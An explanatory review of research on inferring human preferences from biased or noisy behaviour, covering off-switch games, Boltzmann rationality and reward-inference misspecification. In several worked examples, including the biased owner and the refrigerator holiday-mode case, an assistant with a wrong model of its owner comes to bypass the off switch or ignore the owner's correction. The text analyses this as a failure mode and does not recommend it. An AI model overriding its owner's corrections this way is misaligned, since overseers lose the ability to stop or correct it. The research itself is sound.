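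Asking more people doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about the raters whose comparisons of answers help train language models. If stressful work pushes many raters' judgements in the same direction, averaging won't remove the shift, even when each rater judges independently. The paper presents this effect of stress as a hypothesis to test and has no data on whether it happens.

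Standard methods of inferring preferences still assume that choices are noisy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two literatures on such methods, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both assume that people maximize expected reward, attribute what this doesn't explain to random shocks, and arrive at the Boltzmann formula. Economists interpret the shocks more charitably, assuming that the person chooses perfectly but knows something the observer doesn't. On that interpretation, a person who seems to press the off switch by mistake may be making the right decision.

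### The off switch with a biased owner

In the refrigerator example, the job has an 80% chance of being worth +2 and a 20% chance of being worth −3. An owner who makes no random errors but sees every action as 2.5 worse than it is would value the good job at −0.5 and the bad one at −5.5, and so would always press the switch. Deferring to this owner yields 0, while starting at once yields 1 on average. For an assistant that knows about the bias, the incentive to defer, Δ, is therefore −1, which is lower than it would be with an owner who decides by tossing a coin.

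An owner who overestimates the value of every action by 3.5 approves both jobs, because they appear to be worth +5.5 and +0.5. Deferring to the owner then has the same result as starting at once, so Δ is zero and the switch provides no protection.

| Owner | Good job goes ahead | Bad job goes ahead | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Unbiased, β = 1 | 88% | 5% | 0.38 |
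| Sees actions as 2.5 worse, no noise | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| Sees actions as 2.5 worse, β = 1 | 38% | 0.4% | −0.40 |
| Sees actions as 3.5 better, no noise | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Sees actions as 3.5 better, β = 1 | 99.6% | 62% | 0.22 |

Noise improves the decisions of both biased owners, whose answers otherwise wouldn't depend on the job. It makes them sometimes depart from their usual answer, more often when that answer is wrong.

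An assistant that mistakes either noiseless owner for an unbiased one with β = 1 calculates Δ = 0.38 and therefore waits. If the owner always presses, waiting loses an average of 1 per job. If the owner always approves, waiting is no worse than starting at once, but it prevents none of the expected harm of 0.6.

The assistant also draws the wrong conclusion from the owner's decisions. If the jar's contents are the same every week, the first press lowers the assistant's confidence that the job is good from 80% to 33%, and the second lowers it to 6%. The assistant then stops proposing the job. As before, a single approval is enough to stop it asking. About one such approval in 75 was a slip with the noisy owner, but with the owner who approves everything, one in five allows the assistant to throw out the sourdough starter.

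If the assistant correctly models an owner who always presses the switch, it avoids the loss, but only by bypassing the switch. Modeling human bias more accurately makes this assistant more useful but less deferential.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is somewhat rational. The owner who always presses seems to qualify, because this owner makes no random errors and ranks the assistant's plans correctly. The bias cancels out when the owner compares two actions. Suppose the assistant offers to either clear out the refrigerator or do something pointless worth 0, such as turning every jar to face forwards. To the owner, the pointless task looks like −2.5, while clearing out the refrigerator looks like −0.5 if it is a good job and −5.5 if it is a bad one, so the owner's choice reveals which it is. But the assistant has to know the form of the bias to think of offering this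 choice.

A bias of fixed size matters less as the stakes grow. An owner who sees everything as 1.9 units worse than it is makes no mistakes about the refrigerator, while one who sees everything as 2.1 units worse stops every job. If the stakes were ten times larger, neither would make a mistake. Biases that grow with the stakes don't fade in this way. The short-sighted owner from the first section weighed tomorrow's benefit at 2.5 against tonight's noise at 3. At ten times the stakes, the owner weighs 25 against 30 and still presses the switch. The Boltzmann formula predicts that mistakes at these stakes are extremely rare, so an assistant that relies on it will conclude from a single press that the plan is almost certainly bad.

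### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, study how biases affect reward inference, which means working out a reward function from behaviour. They start from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational agent plans. It defines the value V of a situation s by looking one step ahead:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

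For each action a, the agent considers every situation s′ that might come next. It adds the immediate reward r to γ, the discount factor, times the value of s′. It weights each total by the probability P of reaching s′, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest sum. Chan and colleagues create biased humans by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Change | Simulated human |
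|---|---|---|
| max | Better actions are only more likely, not certain | Noisily rational |
| P | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Has an illusion of control |
| P | Good or bad outcomes seem likelier than they are | Optimistic or pessimistic |
| r | Large amounts count for less, and losses weigh more than gains | Loss-averse |
| r + γV | The larger of the two replaces their sum | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
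| γ, or the number of steps | Later rewards count for too little, or not at all | Short-sighted |

They simulated people because checking reward inference requires knowing the true reward function, and nobody has independent access to a real person's. For the first test, they generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three rewards were unknown, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward settings. The assistant watched the simulated human for up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was higher when it gave more probability to the true setting.

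When the assistant wrongly assumed that a biased human was noisily rational, it did very badly. In some cases it gave the true setting less probability than it had before watching the human, so it would have done better to make no inference. Using the wrong model harmed the assistant's inferences far more than any difference between the biases did.

When the assistant had the correct model, biased humans were often more informative than perfectly rational ones. Given enough observation, every type of bias except loss aversion made humans more informative at one or more of the strengths tested. Humans with a fairly strong optimism bias were the most informative. Extreme biases often made inference harder.

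Random errors can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option, as an earlier section explained. Systematic biases can be informative for a related reason. They may cause a person to behave differently under reward functions that would all lead a rational person to do the same thing.

### The short-sighted walker

Chan and colleagues illustrate both results with a walker on a 5 × 5 sheet of ice, with two rewards and a hole that carries a penalty of 10. Each step has a 20% chance of going sideways. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational walker detours around the hole to the far reward in both cases, so an observer learns nothing about the near one's value. A walker who plans just five steps ahead goes for the near reward only if it is worth 1. An observer who knows how far ahead the walker plans can therefore tell the two cases apart.

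The short-sighted walker will mislead an observer who expects a noisily rational one. In a simplified case without the distances and the hole, the walker chooses between a far reward worth 4 and a near one worth 1. The observer initially thinks the near reward is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. At β = 1, a noisily rational walker would choose the near reward 5% of the time if it were worth 1, and 50% of the time if it were worth 4. The short-sighted walker can't see the far reward and always chooses the near one. After one such choice, the probability the observer gives to the near reward's true value of 1 falls from 50% to 9%, and after two, to 1%.

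An observer that assumes the walker is noisier still makes the mistake, but more slowly. At a higher assumed noise level of β = 4, it is 61% sure of the wrong conclusion after one choice and almost 99% sure after ten.

A walker who can't see the far reward will behave the same way whatever it is worth, so its value can't be inferred from these walks, even with the correct model.

In the driving task, too, drivers who planned less well revealed more about their preferences. A simulated driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared enough, they overtook by going off the road. When the observer had the correct model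 of the driver, its average score corresponded to a probability of 50% on the true weight for three steps, 44% for five, and 25% for seven, which is no better than guessing.

### How accurate the model has to be

Nobody will have an exact model of a real person's biases, so it matters how wrong the model can be and still be useful. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, an assistant given the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. They also tested two models of short-sightedness, one in which the human stops planning after a fixed number of steps and one in which the human discounts later rewards too heavily. Assuming the wrong one of these two still worked much better than assuming noisy rationality.

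This is encouraging, but the tests were favourable. Each simulated human had one bias from a short list, and the assistant's model came from the same list. Real people have several biases at once, including some that psychologists may not have described. Chan and colleagues also say that an approximate model may be enough to beat the noisy model, but that gaining from a person's biases still requires a precise one.

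Assuming the wrong type of bias can be as bad as assuming that errors are random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an assistant that assumes short-sightedness may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

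Adding adjustable parameters to a model of a human doesn't necessarily make up for leaving out a bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. They gave a standard model the true reward function and fitted its noise, its discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice to the driver's behaviour. The fitted model drove much more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

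Banerjee and colleagues' method estimates which objects a driver tends to notice or overlook. It recovered most of these tendencies in simulated drivers, but had trouble with a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting parked cars carries such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually noticed them anyway, so their behavior showed little evidence of the bias. Banerjee and colleagues assume the reward is known and infer only the bias, whereas an assistant would have to infer both.

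### Inferring the bias and the preference together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to infer a person's preferences and biases together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model of a person includes preferences, possibly false beliefs, random noise and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person prefers the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person prefers the $110. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind on the 30th day and takes the $100.

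A sophisticated planner foresees such changes of mind, unlike a naive one. In the paper's main example, both would rather eat at a vegetarian cafe than at a donut shop. The naive planner takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the donut shop, and gives in to temptation at the door. The sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how well each explains the observed walks. In one test, someone ate at the donut shop twice and took the long route to the cafe once. The program assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

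Evans and colleagues had 50 people judge the same three walks, and 54% of them also inferred a preference for the cafe. This suggests that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. But both figures are close to 50%, and because the walker was fictional, the experiment can only compare the program with human opinion.

The same behaviour often has several plausible explanations. The walker who stopped at the donut shop on the way to the cafe may like that branch best, or may not have known that a nearer one was open. When participants had no information about what the walker knew or liked, they offered such explanations more often than temptation, and the program also rated them as more likely. The program can at least report this uncertainty instead of settling on one answer.

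More data may not resolve the problem of systematic bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this line of work also assumes a person's way of choosing stays the same over time, which isn't true of someone who learns to avoid a donut shop that tempts them.

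### Learning how people plan from examples

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planning process from data, including any biases. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a reward function and a map. They then searched for the reward function under which the network best predicted the person's observed behaviour.

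This can't work without further assumptions, because a different account of how someone plans can make almost any reward function fit their behavior. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the reward was known in some tasks or that people are close to optimal. Their simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids, and half of them chose noisily. Some were unbiased, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would work.

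Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum reward an assistant would get by acting on the method's inferences. A network trained on the assumption that people plan perfectly scored 67% on average, and one trained on the assumption that their planning is noisily rational scored 80%. Learning the planning process raised this to 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when none were. Without the initial assumption that people are close to optimal, the version with no known rewards scored almost nothing.

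But the network planned imperfectly. When the person was unbiased and noiseless, the two learning methods got about 87% and 86%, while an exact planning algorithm got 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know.

Their detailed results also show that bias can do less harm than noise. The exact algorithm was designed for people who plan almost perfectly. It still got between 88% and 99% of the reward with all five kinds of biased but noiseless people, compared with only 9% with an unbiased person who chose noisily. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, which is nearly all the information the assistant needs in this task. A bias does more damage when it changes where people end up, as it did on the ice.

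The findings also depend on what is measured. Chan and colleagues measured the probability assigned to the true reward, which can be tiny even when an assistant's best guess leads to sensible actions. Shah and colleagues measured the results of the assistant's actions, and found that assuming noisy rationality hurt performance but was far from useless.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed the planning network that had limited Shah and colleagues' method. They trained a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, it scored close to the maximum for every kind of person.

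They also tested the method on simulated robot arms. In one set of demonstrations, the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of its goal. The network learned to correct for this and inferred nearly optimal behaviour, but heavy random noise was harder to correct for. A consistent bias can therefore be less of a problem than noise if an assistant has seen enough examples with the right answers, because it can learn to undo the bias.

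The right answers are hard to get. Schwarzer and colleagues' main experiments used 1,280 tasks with known rewards, which a simulator can supply. For a real person, someone would have to know what the person wanted in each example. The method also requires people to behave the same way when the system is used as they did in training. An owner who becomes short-sighted only when tired would violate this requirement unless the training examples included enough tired people.

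*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers a person's reward function along with how far ahead they plan, and lets this distance change with the situation. In a task where 52 people crossed a simulated road, the method predicted 65% of actions, compared with 55% for a standard method. In another where 47 people drove on a simulated highway, it predicted 72%, compared with 63%.

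Better predictions don't guarantee a better account of what people want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. Kim and colleagues had no true rewards to compare with the reward function they inferred, which was consistent with the one inferred by the standard method.

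Another approach is to look for bias in each judgement separately. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used questions designed to trigger 29 known biases, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these ratings with a fixed noise level answered 1.8% of test questions correctly, down from 42% before training. Changing the noise level didn't help, because it affects how strongly the model learns from the ratings but not which answer most of them favour.

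Horter and colleagues then had a second language model estimate how likely each rating was to be biased, and assigned a higher noise level to those it judged more likely to be biased. This raised accuracy to 68%. The improvement depended on whether the second model could recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected best, but by at most one point for the four it detected worst.

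The correction therefore comes from the second model's opinion of what an unbiased person would say. That is reasonable for textbook questions with known answers, but Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model reinterprets what people explicitly prefer. An assistant that treated presses of its off switch this way would give the least weight to those it considered irrational, including any it had misunderstood.

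## How much a small error in the human model changes the inferred reward

Chan and colleagues simulated only a few biases, so their results don't show how far a slightly wrong human model can mislead an assistant in general. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate human model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

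### Measuring the two errors

An assistant degrades gracefully if a small error in its human model causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred reward, and that error causes only a proportionally small loss in the value of its actions.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's actual probability to its predicted probability, averaged over the person's choices. If the owner allows a plan 88% of the time, a model that predicts 80% has an error of 0.02 and one that predicts 50% has an error of 0.33. One of the paper's measures averages this error over the situations the person encounters, so a terrible prediction about a rare situation adds very little.

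They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters θ. This measure is convenient but can mislead. Doubling every reward changes θ a lot without changing what the assistant should do, while moving an option's value from 0.01 to −0.01 hardly changes θ but reverses the preference between that option and one worth 0.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead compares how two reward functions rank every possible policy. The distance between the two functions is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If an assistant follows the wrong reward function, the share of the available value it can lose is at most a constant times this distance, as long as the environment stays the same. A small error in the reward, measured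 this way, therefore causes only a small loss, so the remaining question is whether a small error in the human model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the human model need not mean a small error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers give the most reward if θ is near 0, and high numbers do if it is near 1. The assistant assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is almost true, but when θ is below 0.001, the person overvalues a tiny interval around one number so much that they are a billion times as likely to pick each number in it as they otherwise would be.

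Suppose that number is 1 and the interval is a trillionth wide. The person's choice still falls in the interval less than once in a thousand times, so the model's error is only about 0.01. But if the assistant sees only one choice, and that choice happens to be 1, the assistant will infer that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

The general theorem covers any decision problem with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed choices and any human model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are even the ones this person is individually most likely to take.

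The construction works by choosing the bias after seeing the data. In the example, more than 999 choices in 1,000 would fall outside the interval, and the assistant would interpret those almost as well as if it knew about the bias. Hong and colleagues accept that such a bias is unlikely in practice.

### When the errors stay proportional

Their second theorem gives a condition under which reward inference does degrade gracefully. Averaged over the possible sets of observed choices,

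squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. To see what it demands, plot the logarithm of the probability of an observed choice against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. It then has a single peak, and the choice counts more and more strongly against values of θ further from that peak.

With plenty of data, the bound follows from a short argument. The assistant infers the θ that best fits the person's choices under its model. This θ can fit better than the true θ by at most the model's error, because no model predicts the choices better than their actual probabilities. If the true θ is at distance d from the inferred one, strong log-concavity means it fits worse by at least (c/2)d², so (c/2)d² is at most the model's error. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity for both the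 person and the assistant's model, but this argument requires it only for the model.

The multiplier 2/c can be large. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between an option worth θ and one worth 0. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, the multiplier is about 10. If θ can lie between −5 and 5, the multiplier is about 300, because a person with θ near either limit almost always makes the same choice, which makes it hard to infer exactly how strong the preference is.

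Log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues describe a small navigation task in which going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a slight error in the model could make the assistant infer the wrong one. A choice that doesn't depend on θ also breaks the assumption, since its curve is flat, but this does no harm if the assistant sees enough other choices that depend on θ.

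Hong and colleagues prove that when people are short-sighted or wrong about the effects of their actions, the model's error is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But these bounds are so loose that they would rarely reassure a designer. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.97 for the person and 0.98 for the model, the formula allows an error of up to 167. A model that predicted all five actions with equal probability would never have an error above 1.6.

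In experiments, however, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the error in the assistant's human model. In one set, simulated people crossed grids with a distant goal, a nearer but less valuable stopping place, and lava. Some underestimated the 30% risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The assistant assumed that they were noisily rational and inferred the value of the goal. In another set, simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

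Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a network to imitate the pooled games and used it in place of the actual human. They then gave the assistant a series of human models, starting with a near-optimal player and moving gradually towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, with no sign of a sudden jump.

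This is encouraging evidence about ordinary mistakes, but the test was easy. The assistant had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and its models of the human varied in only one way as they approached the truth. A model of a real person could be wrong in many ways at once.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the human model leave the assistant's conclusions intact when it has unlimited data. Their main results are:

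| Assistant assumes | Actual person | What the assistant is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational with a different noise level | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | The best policies |
| Perfectly rational | Anything else | Nothing |
| Any standard model | Has a different discount factor, or different beliefs about what actions do | Nothing |

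The first result resembles the one by Milli and colleagues about a wrong β. The second is more surprising, because the owner's errors needn't follow the Boltzmann formula or get rarer as the stakes rise. If the assistant needs to know only which policies are best, it can still identify them when it misjudges how often the owner errs, as long as the owner's most frequent choice in each situation is the right one. The short-sighted owner doesn't meet this condition, because pressing the switch every night is the wrong choice.

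An assistant that knows the best policy may still not defer to the human, because if its model of human error is wrong, it may misjudge how good or bad a plan is.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* finds a similar limit for people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. If the assistant knows only that the person's average loss per choice will shrink towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but no method can reliably recover the full reward function. The assistant can recover the full function if the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth quickly enough.

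### A slightly wrong discount factor

The last row of the table requires the assistant to be exactly right, so it doesn't show how much harm a slightly wrong discount factor could do. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error, there are reward functions for which the assistant's inferred ranking of policies can be essentially unrelated to the true one. The only condition is that the person's actions make some difference to what happens next.

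Suppose the owner is offered a loan worth +1,801 this year and −2,000 next year. The owner should value next year's amounts at 0.91 of their face value, but is slightly short-sighted and uses 0.90. The loan looks worth 1,801 − 1,800 = +1 to the owner, but is really worth 1,801 − 1,820 = −19. An assistant that doesn't know about this bias sees the owner take the loan, infers that its net value is +1, and may arrange more loans.

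The bias does damage here because the loan involves large amounts that nearly cancel. If next year's repayment were worth only −20, the same bias would distort the loan's value by just 0.2. A smaller bias can do the same damage if the amounts are larger, and Skalse and Abate put no limit on the amounts relative to the net value, so no bias is small enough to be safe. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that the observed choices determine a single reward function. Skalse and Abate object that the second assumption is false in most real cases.

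The discount factor is hard to infer from behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that studies of how people discount the future produce widely varying estimates. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with the wrong discount factor can fit people's choices perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. But they also report that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the data leave the rewards uncertain, and that observing people with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors.

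A person's wrong beliefs about what their actions do can be equally damaging. Someone on a grid might think the floor is slippery, so that a step right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. If going straight right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth +2, the person expects an average of +1 and keeps stepping right. An assistant that thinks the floor isn't slippery, and that the person knows this, will infer that going straight right is good.

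A third result, which seems even broader, is that no human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small reward error whenever its predictions are nearly right. In the simplest case, with β = 1, a person allows a plan worth 0.01 about 50.25% of the time and one worth −0.01 about 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point can get the sign wrong, but this hardly matters because so little is at stake. Skalse and Abate show that fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't exclude such cases, because most of that size may come from amounts that cancel out and never affect behaviour.

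### An option the owner rarely faces

An ordinary misunderstanding can cause a serious error even when no large amounts cancel out. Suppose one in a thousand of the owner's decisions is whether to put the refrigerator in holiday mode. Holiday mode is worth −2 because it spoils the food, but the owner has misread the manual and thinks it is worth +2. At β = 1, the owner therefore chooses it 88% of the time.

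The assistant's human model is correct about the other 999 decisions. On this one, it assumes that the owner understands the setting, so for a true value of −2 it predicts that the owner chooses holiday mode only 12% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.5 for this decision but 0.0015 averaged over all thousand. The model is excellent by Hong and colleagues' measure, yet it leads the assistant to infer a value of +2.

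Their bound still holds, since the squared reward error is 16 and the bound allows 29. But the multiplier 2/c is about 19,000, because a decision that comes up so rarely provides little evidence about its reward. Averaging the model error over decisions makes it look small but does not reduce the reward error.

Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem. Once the assistant has inferred a value of +2, it correctly predicts that the owner will choose holiday mode 88% of the time. A model in which the owner misread the manual and the value is −2 makes the same prediction. The two explanations differ only in what the owner would want after learning the truth.

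Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a related problem with long-term plans, using the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A system that understands the goal could do better, but it would be less accurate than the first if it made a few small mistakes about how the person pursues the goal.

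### Confident where it needs correction

Now suppose the assistant starts with no idea whether holiday mode is worth +2 or −2. Its incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.76, so it asks. The owner chooses holiday mode three times, and the assistant becomes 99.75% sure that it is worth +2. Δ falls to −0.23, so the assistant would rather bypass the owner.

The owner then finds the spoiled food, rereads the manual and presses a button to try to stop the assistant from using holiday mode again. If the assistant sees the press but can ignore it, its confidence that the setting is good falls only to 98%, and it still values the setting at 1.93. It would take four presses to make the assistant think the setting was more likely bad than good. The assistant overrules the owner because it learned from the owner's earlier misunderstanding and cannot represent the possibility that the owner has since found out the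 truth.

More data from before the discovery would have made this worse. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (*The Annals of Statistics*, 2006) gives a general result of this kind. When none of the possibilities a Bayesian learner considers is true, its beliefs settle on those whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) extends related results to log-concave models without the usual smoothness conditions. Log-concavity can therefore limit the error in an assistant's estimate without preventing the assistant from becoming overconfident in it. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that a range that a misspecified model gives as 95% likely to contain the right answer may contain it far less often.

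The inferred reward can also be most wrong just before the human acts. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. She cares about it but procrastinates until the last day. An observer that expects only random errors is very confident after six days that she doesn't care. When she does the work, it attributes the whole episode to random error and returns to roughly its original estimate. An assistant with this model would be most willing to cancel the paper just before Alice starts writing. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

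The same would be true of holiday mode. If the assistant had assigned a 10% probability to the owner having the setting's effects backwards, its probability that the setting was good could never have risen above 90%, however often the owner chose it.

### Whether real biases resemble the worst cases

The two sets of theorems are consistent. Hong and colleagues show that the average error is limited under certain conditions, and Skalse and Abate show that the worst error is unlimited without such conditions. Which result matters more depends on how often real people and decisions resemble the counterexamples.

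Hong and colleagues' counterexample can probably be set aside, because nobody's biases are tailored to the particular choices an assistant records. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples are harder to dismiss because they rely on common failings, such as slight short-sightedness, and only the reward function is unusual. Loans, drinking and skipped medical appointments all involve trade-offs between the present and the future, though the amounts usually don't cancel as neatly as in the example.

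Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a human model to fail. They acknowledge that the model might still work for most reward functions, and that ruling out implausible ones could restore the guarantee. In the extreme case where only one step in a task carries reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But designers who rule out reward functions must be sure they haven't ruled out the true one.

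Recent work hasn't removed the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for a simpler method of inference, but they assume the standard model of noisy choice. If the person doesn't behave that way, the inferred reward may differ from the real one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible answers from a language model, split into two groups. People favour the first group by one summary of their comparisons, but the standard reward model, which uses the Boltzmann formula, gives that group the lower average reward. The numbers are artificial, and the preferences are partly circular.

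In the simulations, better human models generally led to better inferences, which supports moderate optimism about average errors. The simulations are weaker evidence about what happens when an assistant acts on those inferences. An assistant looks for the options with the highest inferred reward, so it will tend to find ones whose value it has overestimated. Hong and colleagues concede that some new environments would amplify even small errors in the reward, which is why they don't try to bound the assistant's performance there. Companies can also design offers around known biases, and a short-sighted owner will then be offered tempting loans more often than by chance.

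Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. This would help with the person who works for 99 days towards a goal, because day 100 would count for more than 1% of the score. It wouldn't help with holiday mode, where the wrong model predicts the owner's choices perfectly. The assistant would instead have to find out whether the owner knows what the setting does.

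## Incoherent preferences and the claim that inferred rewards are arbitrary

The owner who had misread the manual chose holiday mode 88% of the time, as would an owner who really benefited from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that all behaviour is ambiguous in this way. Even if an assistant knew what a person would do in every possible situation, that behaviour would fit any reward function. They also argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, doesn't help.

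### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skills, mistakes and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

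The assistant already knows π, so it can predict the person perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching. Its task is to infer p and R from π.

The first result has a one-line proof. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Together, the planner and reward function predict everything the person does, so behaviour can't rule out any reward function. The assistant can't avoid this problem by hedging either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an agent does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

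Other ambiguities in reward inference are milder. Not knowing the overall scale of the rewards, for example, doesn't affect which action is best. Two reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching a rational person in other environments. This doesn't work for an irrational person, because a different planner can account for whatever the person does there.

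Three pairs of planner and reward fit any policy. Each would have a different effect on an assistant that took it seriously and knew what its owner was about to do:

| Planner | Reward | What a press of the switch means | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Stopping is right | Always defers |
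| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Stopping is wrong | Always does the opposite |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | Has no reason to defer or not to |

The first pair treats everyone as perfectly rational, so it implies that an owner who hits the switch while reaching for the light wanted to hit the switch. With the third pair, even a tiny penalty for interrupting the owner would stop the assistant from asking.

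### Why simplicity doesn't help

All three pairs are silly, and one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
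2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three silly pairs.
3. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation of the person's behaviour can be.

If the shortest program for the policy had a million lines and the extra instructions took ten, every pair would need at least about 999,990 lines, and the silly pairs would need at most about 1,000,010.

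A sensible account of the person probably needs more information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to include how strong this bias is in the person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one account therefore seems to require information that isn't in the policy. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the silly pairs over the sensible one.

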